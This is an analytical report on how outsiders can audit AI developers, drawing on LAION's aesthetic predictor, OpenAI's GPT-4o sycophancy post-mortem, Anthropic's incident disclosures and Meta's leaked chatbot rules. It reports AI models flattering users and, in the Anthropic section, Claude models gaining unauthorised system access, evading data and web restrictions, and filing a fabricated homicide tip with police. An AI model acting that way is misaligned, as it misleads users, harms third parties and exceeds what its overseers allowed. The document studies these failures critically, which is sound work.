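Taylor and colleagues then investigated how the predictor was made. They read LAION's announcement, the public code and data repositories, and an academic paper on one of the three datasets Schuhmann used for training. Another of the datasets, LAION-Logos, was hard to find. The announcement mentioned it without a link, and a web search found only the announcement and articles that alluded to it. They eventually searched LAION's public Discord server and found an old message linking to a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explained how he had made the predictor. The video was unlisted, so nobody could have found it with a search engine.

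Schuhmann had worked alone. He tried several designs and kept a simple one because it "worked best just from visual inspection". He included each dataset once, without giving any extra weight, and explained this by his "subjective taste". He was fairly open about the shortcomings. He encouraged others to try bigger datasets and newer models, and he asked for volunteers to redo the preparation of the training data because he could no longer find some of his code. As of January 2026, LAION had still not released a replacement.

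The three datasets consist of pictures that people scored from 1 to 10. The largest, AVA, has 255,530 images, mostly photographs, with about 210 ratings each. Computer-vision researchers copied it in 2012 from an English-language website for photography contests. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions has 146,372 AI-generated images. Its ratings came from 294 volunteers, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of them. LAION-Logos has 26,730 images, which 18 volunteers rated. In both newer datasets, most pictures got only one rating.

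Each dataset was included once, so LAION-Logos, which had only 18 raters, supplied about 6% of the training images, while AVA supplied about 60%. The small number of raters therefore matters less than the concentration of ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which supplied about a third of the images.

The scores also measured different things. Contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes, whereas the volunteers judged each picture on its own. AVA's creators had found that contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, drew lower scores, and warned that without this context it would be difficult to know what a model trained on the scores was measuring. For the same reason, they kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, and found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages, which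 discard that information.

A tester who scored more pictures could work out that the predictor rewards realism, but she could not learn that one person had chosen the design by eye, that he had combined contest votes with ratings of a different kind, or that people who made the training data had published warnings about it. One warning, in the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, was that the raters were mostly Western AI enthusiasts whose preferences were not universal.

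### Whether this history explains the scores

Taylor and colleagues took up trace ethnography partly because Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studies algorithms, argues that an audit can show that a bias exists but cannot "explain conclusively how that disparate impact came about". Trace ethnography gave them a plausible but not conclusive account of the cause, and the account is stronger for some of the biases than for others.

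The most plausible part of Taylor and colleagues' account is their suggestion that realistic pictures may score well because most of the training images were photographs. But a model would learn to give such pictures high scores only if the photographs, or realistic pictures in general, had received better ratings than the rest. Taylor and colleagues compare the datasets' sizes and raters, but not their average scores.

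The paper has less support for its claim that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste, and for linking this to the result for women. He chose the design and the mix of datasets, but more than 50 million contest votes and about 200,000 volunteer ratings determined what the model learned from them. Nothing in the video or the repositories shows that he preferred pictures of women. The volunteers' documentation describes their taste as leaning towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric", which does not obviously explain a preference for Paris street scenes either. The paper attributes the strong results for Japanese prints to a long Western fascination with Asian art. That may be right, but it would be hard for any result to contradict an explanation of this kind.

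The predictor works from a list of numbers that a separate model, CLIP, produces to represent each picture. Earlier researchers had found gender and cultural biases when developers used CLIP to filter images. Some of the predictor's bias may therefore come from CLIP rather than from LAION's raters.

Someone could largely settle the matter by retraining the predictor without the contest photographs, or with ratings from a different group of people, and scoring the same museum images. If the pattern changed, the ratings would be a cause, and if it didn't, CLIP would look more likely. This should be feasible because the datasets are public and the model is small, although without the missing code, the rebuilt version would not be an exact copy.

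An auditor could report some of these findings without waiting for the experiment. A developer that picks a model by eye and overlooks published warnings about its data has weak controls, whether or not those lapses caused a particular bias. These weaknesses would also be a reason to check its next model carefully.

The records leave some questions that only people could answer. Taylor and colleagues could not establish why Schuhmann chose those three datasets, or what LAION's members think about the predictor's spread through the industry. They recommend longer observation and interviews for such questions. The study also covers only part of Nader's vertical slice. Many of the highest-scoring pictures came from websites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, but the study lists only the web domains and does not include the artists' views.

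Using the unlisted video also raised an ethical problem. The authors justified it partly by pointing to LAION's support for scraping other people's data and its refusal to remove artists' work. This is not very convincing, because Schuhmann's expectations about who would watch his video do not depend on how LAION treats artists. Nader's distinction between private lives and public conduct gives a better defence, since Schuhmann was explaining the design of a tool that companies went on to use.

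### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

Schuhmann recorded his reasoning because he wanted others to continue the work. Companies that sell AI have less reason to do so. Stability AI disclosed that it had used LAION's data for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but it described the training data of a 2024 version only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suspect that growing scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers made companies more secretive. Unless someone leaks a company's documents or a court demands them, outsiders mostly depend on what the company publishes about itself.

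In spring 2025, OpenAI published an unusually informative account of an update it had made on April 24 and 25 to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI saw by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong and began restoring the previous version the next day.

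OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. The model's results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

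OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good quantitative results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It launched the update, citing the positive response of users who had tried it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Anyone with an account could discover that the released model was sycophantic, and many people soon did, but using the model could not show them that people inside OpenAI had doubts before the release, or that the company had weighed those doubts against its measurements and gone ahead. The invented hiring example described a similar decision, in which a product manager saw a disparity before launch and accepted it. OpenAI's staff knew less than that manager, since nobody had identified the fault. But the company had a warning and a procedure that let good average results override it, and a better test for sycophancy would not have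 fixed that procedure.

The account also shows that OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. An auditor could have found the missing test before the launch, without using the model, by checking which test, if any, covered each behaviour the Model Spec discouraged.

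OpenAI was less certain about what had gone wrong in training. Developers train such models partly by rating their answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main rating, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

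This was OpenAI's second explanation. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared three days earlier and blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer version, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure. Readers of the first version would have thought the episode was only a mistake in training. The testers' doubts showed that it was also a mistake in decision-making, but the public learned of them only because OpenAI chose to write more.

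Even the second version leaves out much that an auditor would ask for. OpenAI does not disclose how many testers had doubts, what they wrote, who approved the launch or whether a deadline or a competitor influenced the decision. It attributes the decision throughout to "we". The admission is probably true, since it made the company look bad. But it is also about the mildest explanation available, that well-meaning people trusted the wrong numbers, and outsiders have no records to check it against.

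### Late discoveries at Anthropic

A company's own account can reveal incidents that nobody outside the company knew about. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It described Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

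Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

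The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about it on Wednesday, October 7, according to a police statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

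Of that delay, detection took 72 days and telling the police took another nine, so faster reporting would have made little difference. The more important failure was that nobody noticed sooner. Anthropic's response fits this reading, since it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". A test of Claude Haiku 4.5 might reproduce the false tip, but it would not show how long the company takes to read its own logs.

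Anthropic had missed an incident before. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing files to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

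Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but anyone who had relied on the July account would have counted three incidents instead of four. The company also found the error because it was preparing its records for someone else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic risk report that corrected an earlier one. The same report covered a separate breach by workers at outside data-labelling firms, which Anthropic learned about from an outside tip. In these cases, an outsider or the prospect of one prompted the company to find what its own checks had missed.

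The October report is selective as well as late. Anthropic said it did not name the organisations involved because they had asked it not to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are reasonable grounds, but leaving out the names limits what readers can verify. The public could check the murder tip because the Philadelphia police confirmed it. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". In this case the impact does seem to have been minimal, partly because of a spam filter. The police emphasised the victims and grieving families behind unsolved cases.

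### What AI companies leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts after something had gone wrong. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers routine disclosure. It scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Thirty-four questions concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, and gave companies a chance to respond to the findings.

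The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The best-known American developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the questions, made some of them stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that this edition was the first to change the original questions. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, since Meta, Mistral and OpenAI had been scored before and lost 29, 37 and 14 points. But stricter questions might explain a good part of those losses. The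 clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use for training, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test questions. Most companies publish results of capability and risk tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Companies therefore withhold information close to what Taylor and colleagues needed for their history of the predictor: where the data came from, who rated it and how the developer combined it.

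Releasing a model for anyone to download does not solve this. Among developers that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers disclose more, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code. LAION's members even discussed their work where strangers could read it, but the researchers still needed some luck to find the video.

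A high score on the index also depends partly on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers did considerably better. Wan and colleagues score whether a company has disclosed something, but outsiders usually can't check whether the disclosure is true. A few questions cover how the company organises the staff who build and release the model, how it divides computing power among teams, and whether it protects whistleblowers. None covers who approved a release or whether anyone objected, so OpenAI would have earned no points for revealing that its testers had doubts.

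## Fieldwork and interviews with the people who build AI

Taylor and colleagues recommended observation and interviews for the questions that LAION's records left open. Anthropologists have used both methods to study AI developers for decades. Diana Forsythe, a pioneer of this research, did long fieldwork among engineers who built expert systems. These programs were meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, by applying facts and rules that the engineers had collected from the specialist. After Forsythe died in 1997, her colleagues collected her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us*.

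### What the engineers left out

The engineers said their programs could "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that a program might handle the cases its rules covered and then fail badly on a case just outside them. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports that the engineers considered this common failure a purely technical problem. She thought it also came from their own unspoken assumptions.

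Forsythe had noticed that the engineers kept the word "work" for building systems, as Widder recounts in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). They didn't count writing grant applications, going to meetings or interviewing specialists, and they found the interviews boring. Forsythe connected these omissions with what the engineers left out of their programs. They valued knowledge that somebody could state and write down, and neglected what people learn from colleagues and from the place where they work. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an MIT course essay about Forsythe's research, adds that they tended to rely on a single expert and to ignore tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but can't easily explain. A program with these gaps lacks much of what a doctor uses when a patient doesn't fit the textbook, and Forsythe blamed such gaps for medical systems'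 failure to give useful diagnoses.

A tester with enough unusual patient records could have found the fault without meeting any engineers. But the fieldwork gave a reason to expect it in the next program too, because the same people would interview the next specialist in the same way.

Roy objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. Any formal way of representing knowledge commits its users to certain categories and ways of reasoning, so it biases what they can record. On this view, even an engineer who greatly respected tacit knowledge would have had trouble getting it into the software. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, since better interviewing would help only if the software could store the answers.

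Forsythe found a possible cause that few testers would have thought of, which supports Seaver's view that audits alone cannot explain how a bias arose. But she did not prove that it was the cause. To confirm it, someone would have had to watch several specialists at work, build a second program from those observations, and see whether it handled unusual cases better than the first.

Forsythe also wrote about the ethics of studying people more powerful than herself. The anthropologist Elise Edwards notes that most discussions of fieldwork ethics assume the researcher has more power than the people being studied. According to AcaWiki's summary of Forsythe's book *Studying Those Who Study Us*, anthropologists of technology had less power than their informants and belonged to the same social world. An engineer could read what Forsythe published and dispute it, and a laboratory that disliked her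 work could stop cooperating. A promise to protect informants gave her little guidance, because a secretary who described how the head of a laboratory ran it might need a great deal of protection when he needed none.

Forsythe also had a family connection to computing, and one of her essays is subtitled "Doing Ethnographic Research in My Parents' Field". The connection could have made her reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, but AcaWiki calls her "an unabashedly critical scholar". The book includes a response by one of her critics, James Fleck, and her reply, so readers can judge the dispute themselves.

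### Which ethical complaints count

More than two decades later, Widder found that developers still separated "real" work from the rest. Between early 2021 and late 2023 he interviewed 75 people remotely, most for about an hour. Most worked at companies, from startups to multinationals, and others worked on open-source projects, at universities or as activists. They lived on four continents, mostly in North America and Europe, and 57 were men.

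Widder often asked people which tasks excited them and which felt like a chore. The most common chore was the paperwork for releasing a new system. It included ethics questionnaires and often model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, performance and limits. One person compared the release steps to a Byzantine "trap". On another team, the only woman, a machine learning engineer, had once worked out how to get a product through these steps, and her colleagues had left the job to her ever since.

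Another engineer disliked model cards because the answers were "subjective" and a colleague might fill in the same card differently. His team was building software to generate the numbers automatically, and he wasn't sure the questions needed a person. An auditor who only checked whether each model had a completed card could pass both teams. She would do better to ask who had filled in the cards, how long it took, and whether an answer had ever changed a release.

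Widder argues that companies take ethical complaints more seriously when they are backed by numbers or outside authorities, which puts complaints based on personal experience at a disadvantage. People can then dismiss a harm simply because no one has counted it. For example, a man who made deepfakes, realistic fake videos of people, wanted an "objective" debate about their benefits and disadvantages. He knew that most deepfakes were pornography, but doubted that this mattered much, partly because nobody knew how many users made it.

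Widder's most detailed case is about a woman who worked on virtual reality software that showed every user white hands. She asked her team to offer other skin colours and to make the software usable by people with one hand. She first cited research on why diversity helps and why it would bring customers back. When that failed, she explained that it had felt strange to see white hands in place of her own. She was the only woman of colour on the team, and worried that colleagues would attribute her view to her identity. They told her nobody had asked for the features, and made the hands grey.

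This case fits Widder's argument imperfectly, because the woman began with the kind of evidence that companies supposedly respect, and it did not persuade her colleagues. They objected that there was no demand, since by "nobody" they meant no paying customer. Commercial interest also helps explain one of Widder's more positive examples, a team making a body-scanning product. Its members tried the scanner on themselves and designed the app for users who might find the results upsetting, and one of them attributed this care partly to their passion for the customer. The interviews show that personal experience often fails to persuade a company, but they are weaker evidence that a different form of complaint would have succeeded.

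A test of the finished software would show only that every user got the same grey pair of hands, which might count as equal treatment. Other objections have nothing to do with how a product behaves. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, recalls a 2018 conversation with a woman he calls Francine, a user experience worker at a large business software company. She and her colleagues had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at international borders. When the client asked for help with its installation, Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter objecting. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a chief officer basically told them to do their jobs and said that refusing this client would "open a can of worms". The company hired an outside contractor to do the work.

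Francine objected to a decision about whom to serve. The software itself may have worked perfectly, in which case no test of it would have found a problem. Wong uses her story to argue that researchers have spent too much effort on ethics tools for individual employees, who often can't change a company's decisions. One story can't show how common such refusals are, but it shows that an employee can notice a harm, raise it through her managers and change almost nothing. Auditors should therefore follow a few real objections from start to finish, because a channel for raising concerns is of little use if managers routinely overrule the concerns raised.

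### Clients, labels and power

Many of the people who shape an AI system do not work for its developer. Companies often hire outside workers to label training data, for example by marking which comments are abusive. In 2022, Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang proposed that researchers "study up" this process. Paudel's summary of their paper, *Studying up Machine Learning Data* (2023), explains that they want research on datasets and labelling to take account of power.

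They prefer to speak of power because people who talk of bias tend to blame the data or the workers' prejudices. Suppose a client pays workers for each comment they label and rejects any label that differs from its answer key. A worker who recognises a comment as a joke between friends will lose money by saying so if the key labels it differently. A researcher who sees only the finished labels might blame the workers' bias and recommend hiring a more diverse group. But the new workers would have the same key and pay, and would probably learn to give the same answers.

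The argument is persuasive where a client controls the work, but it doesn't cover every dataset. The volunteers who rated pictures for LAION had no client, but they were a narrow group of enthusiasts. "Bias" describes that problem quite well, and recruiting different people might help.

The paper is a commentary on earlier research, so it offers a way to investigate labelling but no new evidence about a particular dataset. "Power" is also too vague a criterion for an audit. An auditor would need to turn it into things she can check, such as the client's written instructions, the rate of pay, the share of labels the client rejected and whether workers could appeal. She would still have to measure the labels to find out whether changing any of these made a difference.

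### From defendants to judges

The most direct attempt to apply Nader's idea to research on algorithms concerned American criminal courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep them in jail until trial. Many courts give judges a score from a pretrial risk assessment, an algorithm that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime.

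In 2016 Chelsea Barabas was on a research team that planned a platform for auditing the accuracy and bias of tools used to assess people awaiting trial. The team hoped that better tools would lead judges to release more people. Barabas recalls in *Refusal in Data Ethics* (2022) that the team asked a group of community organisers to help design the platform, and they refused. The organisers thought the main problem was that the tools, however accurate, assessed only the people awaiting trial. They pointed out that the same court records could show how judges decided whom to release.

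*Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) uses this experience to argue that the field of algorithmic fairness should turn its attention to people in power. Doing so changes how a researcher interprets the data. Suppose a man spends three days in jail because he can't pay $500 bail. A researcher studying defendants would ask whether he was likely to return to court, and would treat his detention as the court's response to that risk. A researcher studying judges would ask why the judge set an amount he couldn't pay, and whether the law allowed it. Barabas argues that judges increasingly depart from laws that make pretrial detention the exception, and a more accurate risk score for defendants would not necessarily change that.

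*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes how the team then built a risk score for judges. The score predicts a judge's "Failure to Adhere" to the Constitution, a play on the "Failure to Appear" that the courts' tools predict. In the jurisdiction the team studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the person was still in jail 24 hours later. The team therefore counted a failure whenever someone spent more than 48 hours in jail on bail they could not afford. It also searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education, because courts record such details about defendants but not about judges.

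The team reports a score of 79% on a measure called ROC AUC. Given one random case that ended in a "failure" and one that didn't, the model would rank the two correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team calls this a substantial improvement on the tools used to assess defendants, citing 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment and 65% for COMPAS. The comparison is unfair because the COMPAS figure is for accuracy, a different measure, and because whether someone stays in jail for two days may be easier to predict than whether they will miss a court date months later.

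The definition of failure is also doubtful. It seems to assume that anyone still in jail after 48 hours had no proper review, so a judge who held the review and lawfully left bail unchanged would count as having violated the Constitution. That would be a serious fault in a system for disciplining judges, but the team does not seem to have intended to build one. MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls the work a "speculative project", and Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, regards it as more of a thought exercise than a practical tool. It works well as a thought exercise, because anyone who thinks it unfair to assess a judge by age and marital status has to explain why it is fair to assess a defendant that way.

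The team learned more from trying to get the data. Court records are public in principle, but courts often refuse to release usable data, so volunteers in New York and Massachusetts sit in courtrooms and write down what happens. As university researchers, the team obtained records to study trends in judges' bail decisions. The state then paused that study because it considered questions about judges' behaviour too politically risky, and the researchers reused the data for their model. Movva notes that courts hand over defendants' details for analysis without similar protection. Souleles's investors had only ignored him, but these officials controlled the evidence about their own court system and could stop a study already under way.

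Barabas argues more broadly that researchers put too much faith in proving harm with numbers, because institutions rarely change in response. This goes too far as a general rule. Widder, who shares many of Barabas's concerns, notes that witnesses before Congress have cited a well-known test showing that facial recognition worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. Obermeyer and colleagues' measurements led a developer to work on a better health algorithm. Numbers seem to have more effect when somebody with the power to change the system already wants to fix it, and the organisers did not believe this was true of the courts.

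### What judges do with the scores

The organisers' doubts about auditing the tools look stronger given how judges use them. Movva cites research in Kentucky which found that judges did not always follow the scores and differed in how they used them. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania about a risk assessment the state had recently introduced for sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Even a flawless test of that tool's accuracy could have shown almost nothing about the sentences people received.

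Esthappan, in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), studied pretrial decisions in four large criminal courts and asked how judges' concern for their legitimacy affected their use of risk scores. techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a repost of a report from The Verge, describes the method in more detail. Over a year in 2022 and 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, observed 50 hours of bond court, read case files and local news coverage, and talked to other people in the court system. The judges used the tools inconsistently, but relied on the scores to get through lower-stakes cases quickly.

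This complicates the organisers' case. If judges rely on scores when they are in a hurry, errors in the tool can still put people in jail, so somebody should test it. The tester can use the interviews to decide where to look. Average accuracy across all defendants would matter less than accuracy in the minor cases that judges decide quickly.

The studies by Pruss and Esthappan are about the officials who use these systems, not the people who build them, but unlike much of the research on developers, they concern identifiable tools in actual courts. An auditor examining the Pennsylvania tool could therefore use Pruss's finding directly. Widder's findings are about habits across an industry. An auditor could use them to decide what to ask at a particular company, but not as evidence that the company has the same habits.

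### How far to trust an interview

Studies of this kind usually involve a few dozen people, which is enough to discover common practices but not to measure how common they are. If 10% of all judges did something unusual and would admit it, a random sample of 27 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. But if about half of the 27 said they did it, the true share could be anywhere between about 30% and 70%. Researchers who study up can also seldom draw a random sample. Widder chose participants for their relevance and asked them to suggest others, and some spoke to him about concerns that their employers had left unaddressed. He writes that "many" participants saw their complaints from personal experience dismissed, but gives no number. That may be reasonable, since a percentage from such a sample would look more informative than it was.

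Individual accounts can be one-sided too. Only Francine reports what the chief officer told her, and only the colleague who made the request reports what the virtual reality team thought of it. An auditor inside those companies could interview the other people involved and ask to see the letter or the request. If several people who disagree about a decision describe the same sequence of events, the account becomes much more credible, even with a small sample.

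People also try to present themselves well. A judge might prefer to tell a researcher that she ignores the algorithm because this makes her sound independent, while a manager at an AI company might say that he takes every warning seriously. Esthappan's research shows how to check such claims against records. Case files can show whether a judge who claims to ignore the scores nearly always decides as they recommend. Even if she does, she may have reached the same decisions alone, so the researcher still needs to watch her in court and ask how she decides. At an AI company, a researcher could compare a manager's account of a launch with the messages and test results from that week.

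Researchers outside the company can rarely make that comparison, and their informants may have signed agreements with their employers limiting what they can say. Wong does not name Francine's company, and Widder describes people only by their jobs and products, so nobody can link the virtual reality case to a product and ask the company for its side. Wong also spoke to Francine in 2018 and Widder finished his interviews in 2023, so neither account can show how any AI company handles objections in 2026.

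Researchers also risk coming to share the outlook of the people they study. Widder, a man with a computing degree, thinks many participants saw him as one of their own, which probably made them more candid. He had also campaigned against surveillance technology, which may have inclined him to believe the people who complained. He states both facts in the paper, so readers can allow for them, but disclosure doesn't remove the influence. A better safeguard would be to have a second researcher with different sympathies read the same transcripts.

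Hosts can also influence research by deciding what to give access to. Barabas describes negotiating with a state court administration for data when an official suggested that the team evaluate electronic monitoring of defendants instead. The team considered agreeing as a possible way to get the data it wanted, but first consulted James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against such monitoring. He warned against relying only on what the courts collect, and pointed to a well-known study that had adjusted for 122 factors but not for whether people had jobs or housing, or how strict their supervising officers were. The team declined the offer.

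## Leaks, lawsuits and government demands for documents

The court officials who tried to redirect Barabas's team could do so because they controlled the records. AI companies usually control their records too, but they lose some of that control when somebody leaks a document, sues them or has the legal power to demand answers.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined what the company's chatbots could say. Staff and contractors were to follow these "Content Risk Standards" when they built and trained the bots. The version of the report published by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quotes a rule that allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A bot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of the child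 was a masterpiece, or write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also invent a story that a living British royal had chlamydia, provided it added that the story was untrue.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported some of this behaviour, finding that Meta's bots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. The document showed that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved rules that treated romantic replies to children as acceptable. A reader of the Journal's report alone could reasonably have assumed that a safeguard had failed, but improving a filter to match the approved rules would have left the behaviour in place.

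It can be hard to infer a system's rules from its outputs. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering her breasts with her hands, the standards let the bot respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. A tester would probably have mistaken this response for a bug.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romance with children, the company removed them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous" and contrary to Meta's policies, which he admitted it had enforced inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the updated rules, so outsiders could not check the correction. In his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts objected that Meta had used the rules internally and changed them only because of Reuters. He added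 that the company supposedly kept children off its platforms, yet its rules repeatedly described hypothetical conversations with them.

Stone's explanation is hard to accept in full. The same rules forbade bots to describe a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had thought about where to draw the line. It seems more likely that some of the people who approved the 200-page document never read this page. The document lists the departments that approved the rules but doesn't record anyone's questions or objections, so it can't show whether that happened.

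Willison called documents like this some of the best available guides to how such systems can be expected to behave. This one is a good guide to what Meta would tolerate, but it carried a warning that it did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies. Someone would still have to test the bots to learn how often they flirted with children. Readers also saw only parts of one document, and none of the policies that Stone said it contradicted.

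### What NASA's records explained

A researcher needs records of many decisions over several years, not just a rulebook, to explain how well-qualified people came to approve it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had such records for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

A rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, put a piece of the rubber in iced water at a public hearing and showed that it was slow to spring back when cold. This simple test of the part was convincing, but it could not explain why NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had kept flying despite finding damaged O-rings since 1981.

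In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan drew on the huge collection of NASA documents that the investigation had left in the National Archives, transcripts of investigators' interviews, and her own interviews. The paperwork from preflight reviews persuaded her that managers had mostly followed safety rules, rather than breaking them to keep to the schedule as she had first suspected. When a shuttle came back with a damaged seal, engineers analysed the damage, calculated that a margin of safety remained, and formally accepted the risk. The next safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, and somewhat worse damage then looked acceptable too. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

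The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight, when hot gas had leaked past them badly. NASA's managers answered that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The engineers believed that cold made the problem worse but could not quantify the effect, and Thiokol's managers eventually withdrew the advice. Vaughan argues that both sides had learned to treat an engineering objection without numbers as a weak one. OpenAI made a similar decision about its sycophantic update to GPT-4o when it gave good measurements more weight than its testers' unease. Outsiders know of that decision only from OpenAI, whereas Vaughan could read what NASA's engineers had written before the accident.

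The presidential commission had used much of the same material but was harder on the managers, faulting them for a flawed decision and for keeping the engineers' doubts from their superiors. Two careful readers of a full archive can therefore still disagree about blame, although the archive does narrow their disagreement. After Vaughan's work, it is hard to argue that the managers simply ignored their own procedures, and only telling people to obey the rules would not have addressed the problem.

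Vaughan had two advantages that are rare in research on AI. NASA required its engineers to write down why they considered each flight safe, and a national disaster then led the government to collect and preserve those records.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In an American civil lawsuit, the parties can demand each other's documents and question witnesses under oath, in a stage called discovery. Readers of court papers need to distinguish allegations, exhibits and findings. An allegation is a party's claim. An exhibit is a document or other item that a party puts before the court, and it may be authentic and still contain a mistaken opinion. A finding is what a judge or jury decides about a disputed fact.

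Most of what the public has read about *Raine v. OpenAI* consists of allegations. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. The Raines allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. They also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled staff who asked for more time.

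Part of this was already public. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that OpenAI's safety testers had about a week to do their tests. OpenAI replied that the launch was stressful but that it had not cut corners. Plaintiffs write a complaint before discovery, so they mostly rely on news reports, published documents and their own records. In their amended complaint of October 2025, the Raines compared successive versions of OpenAI's public instructions for its models, a method Taylor and colleagues could also have used, and alleged that the company had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm.

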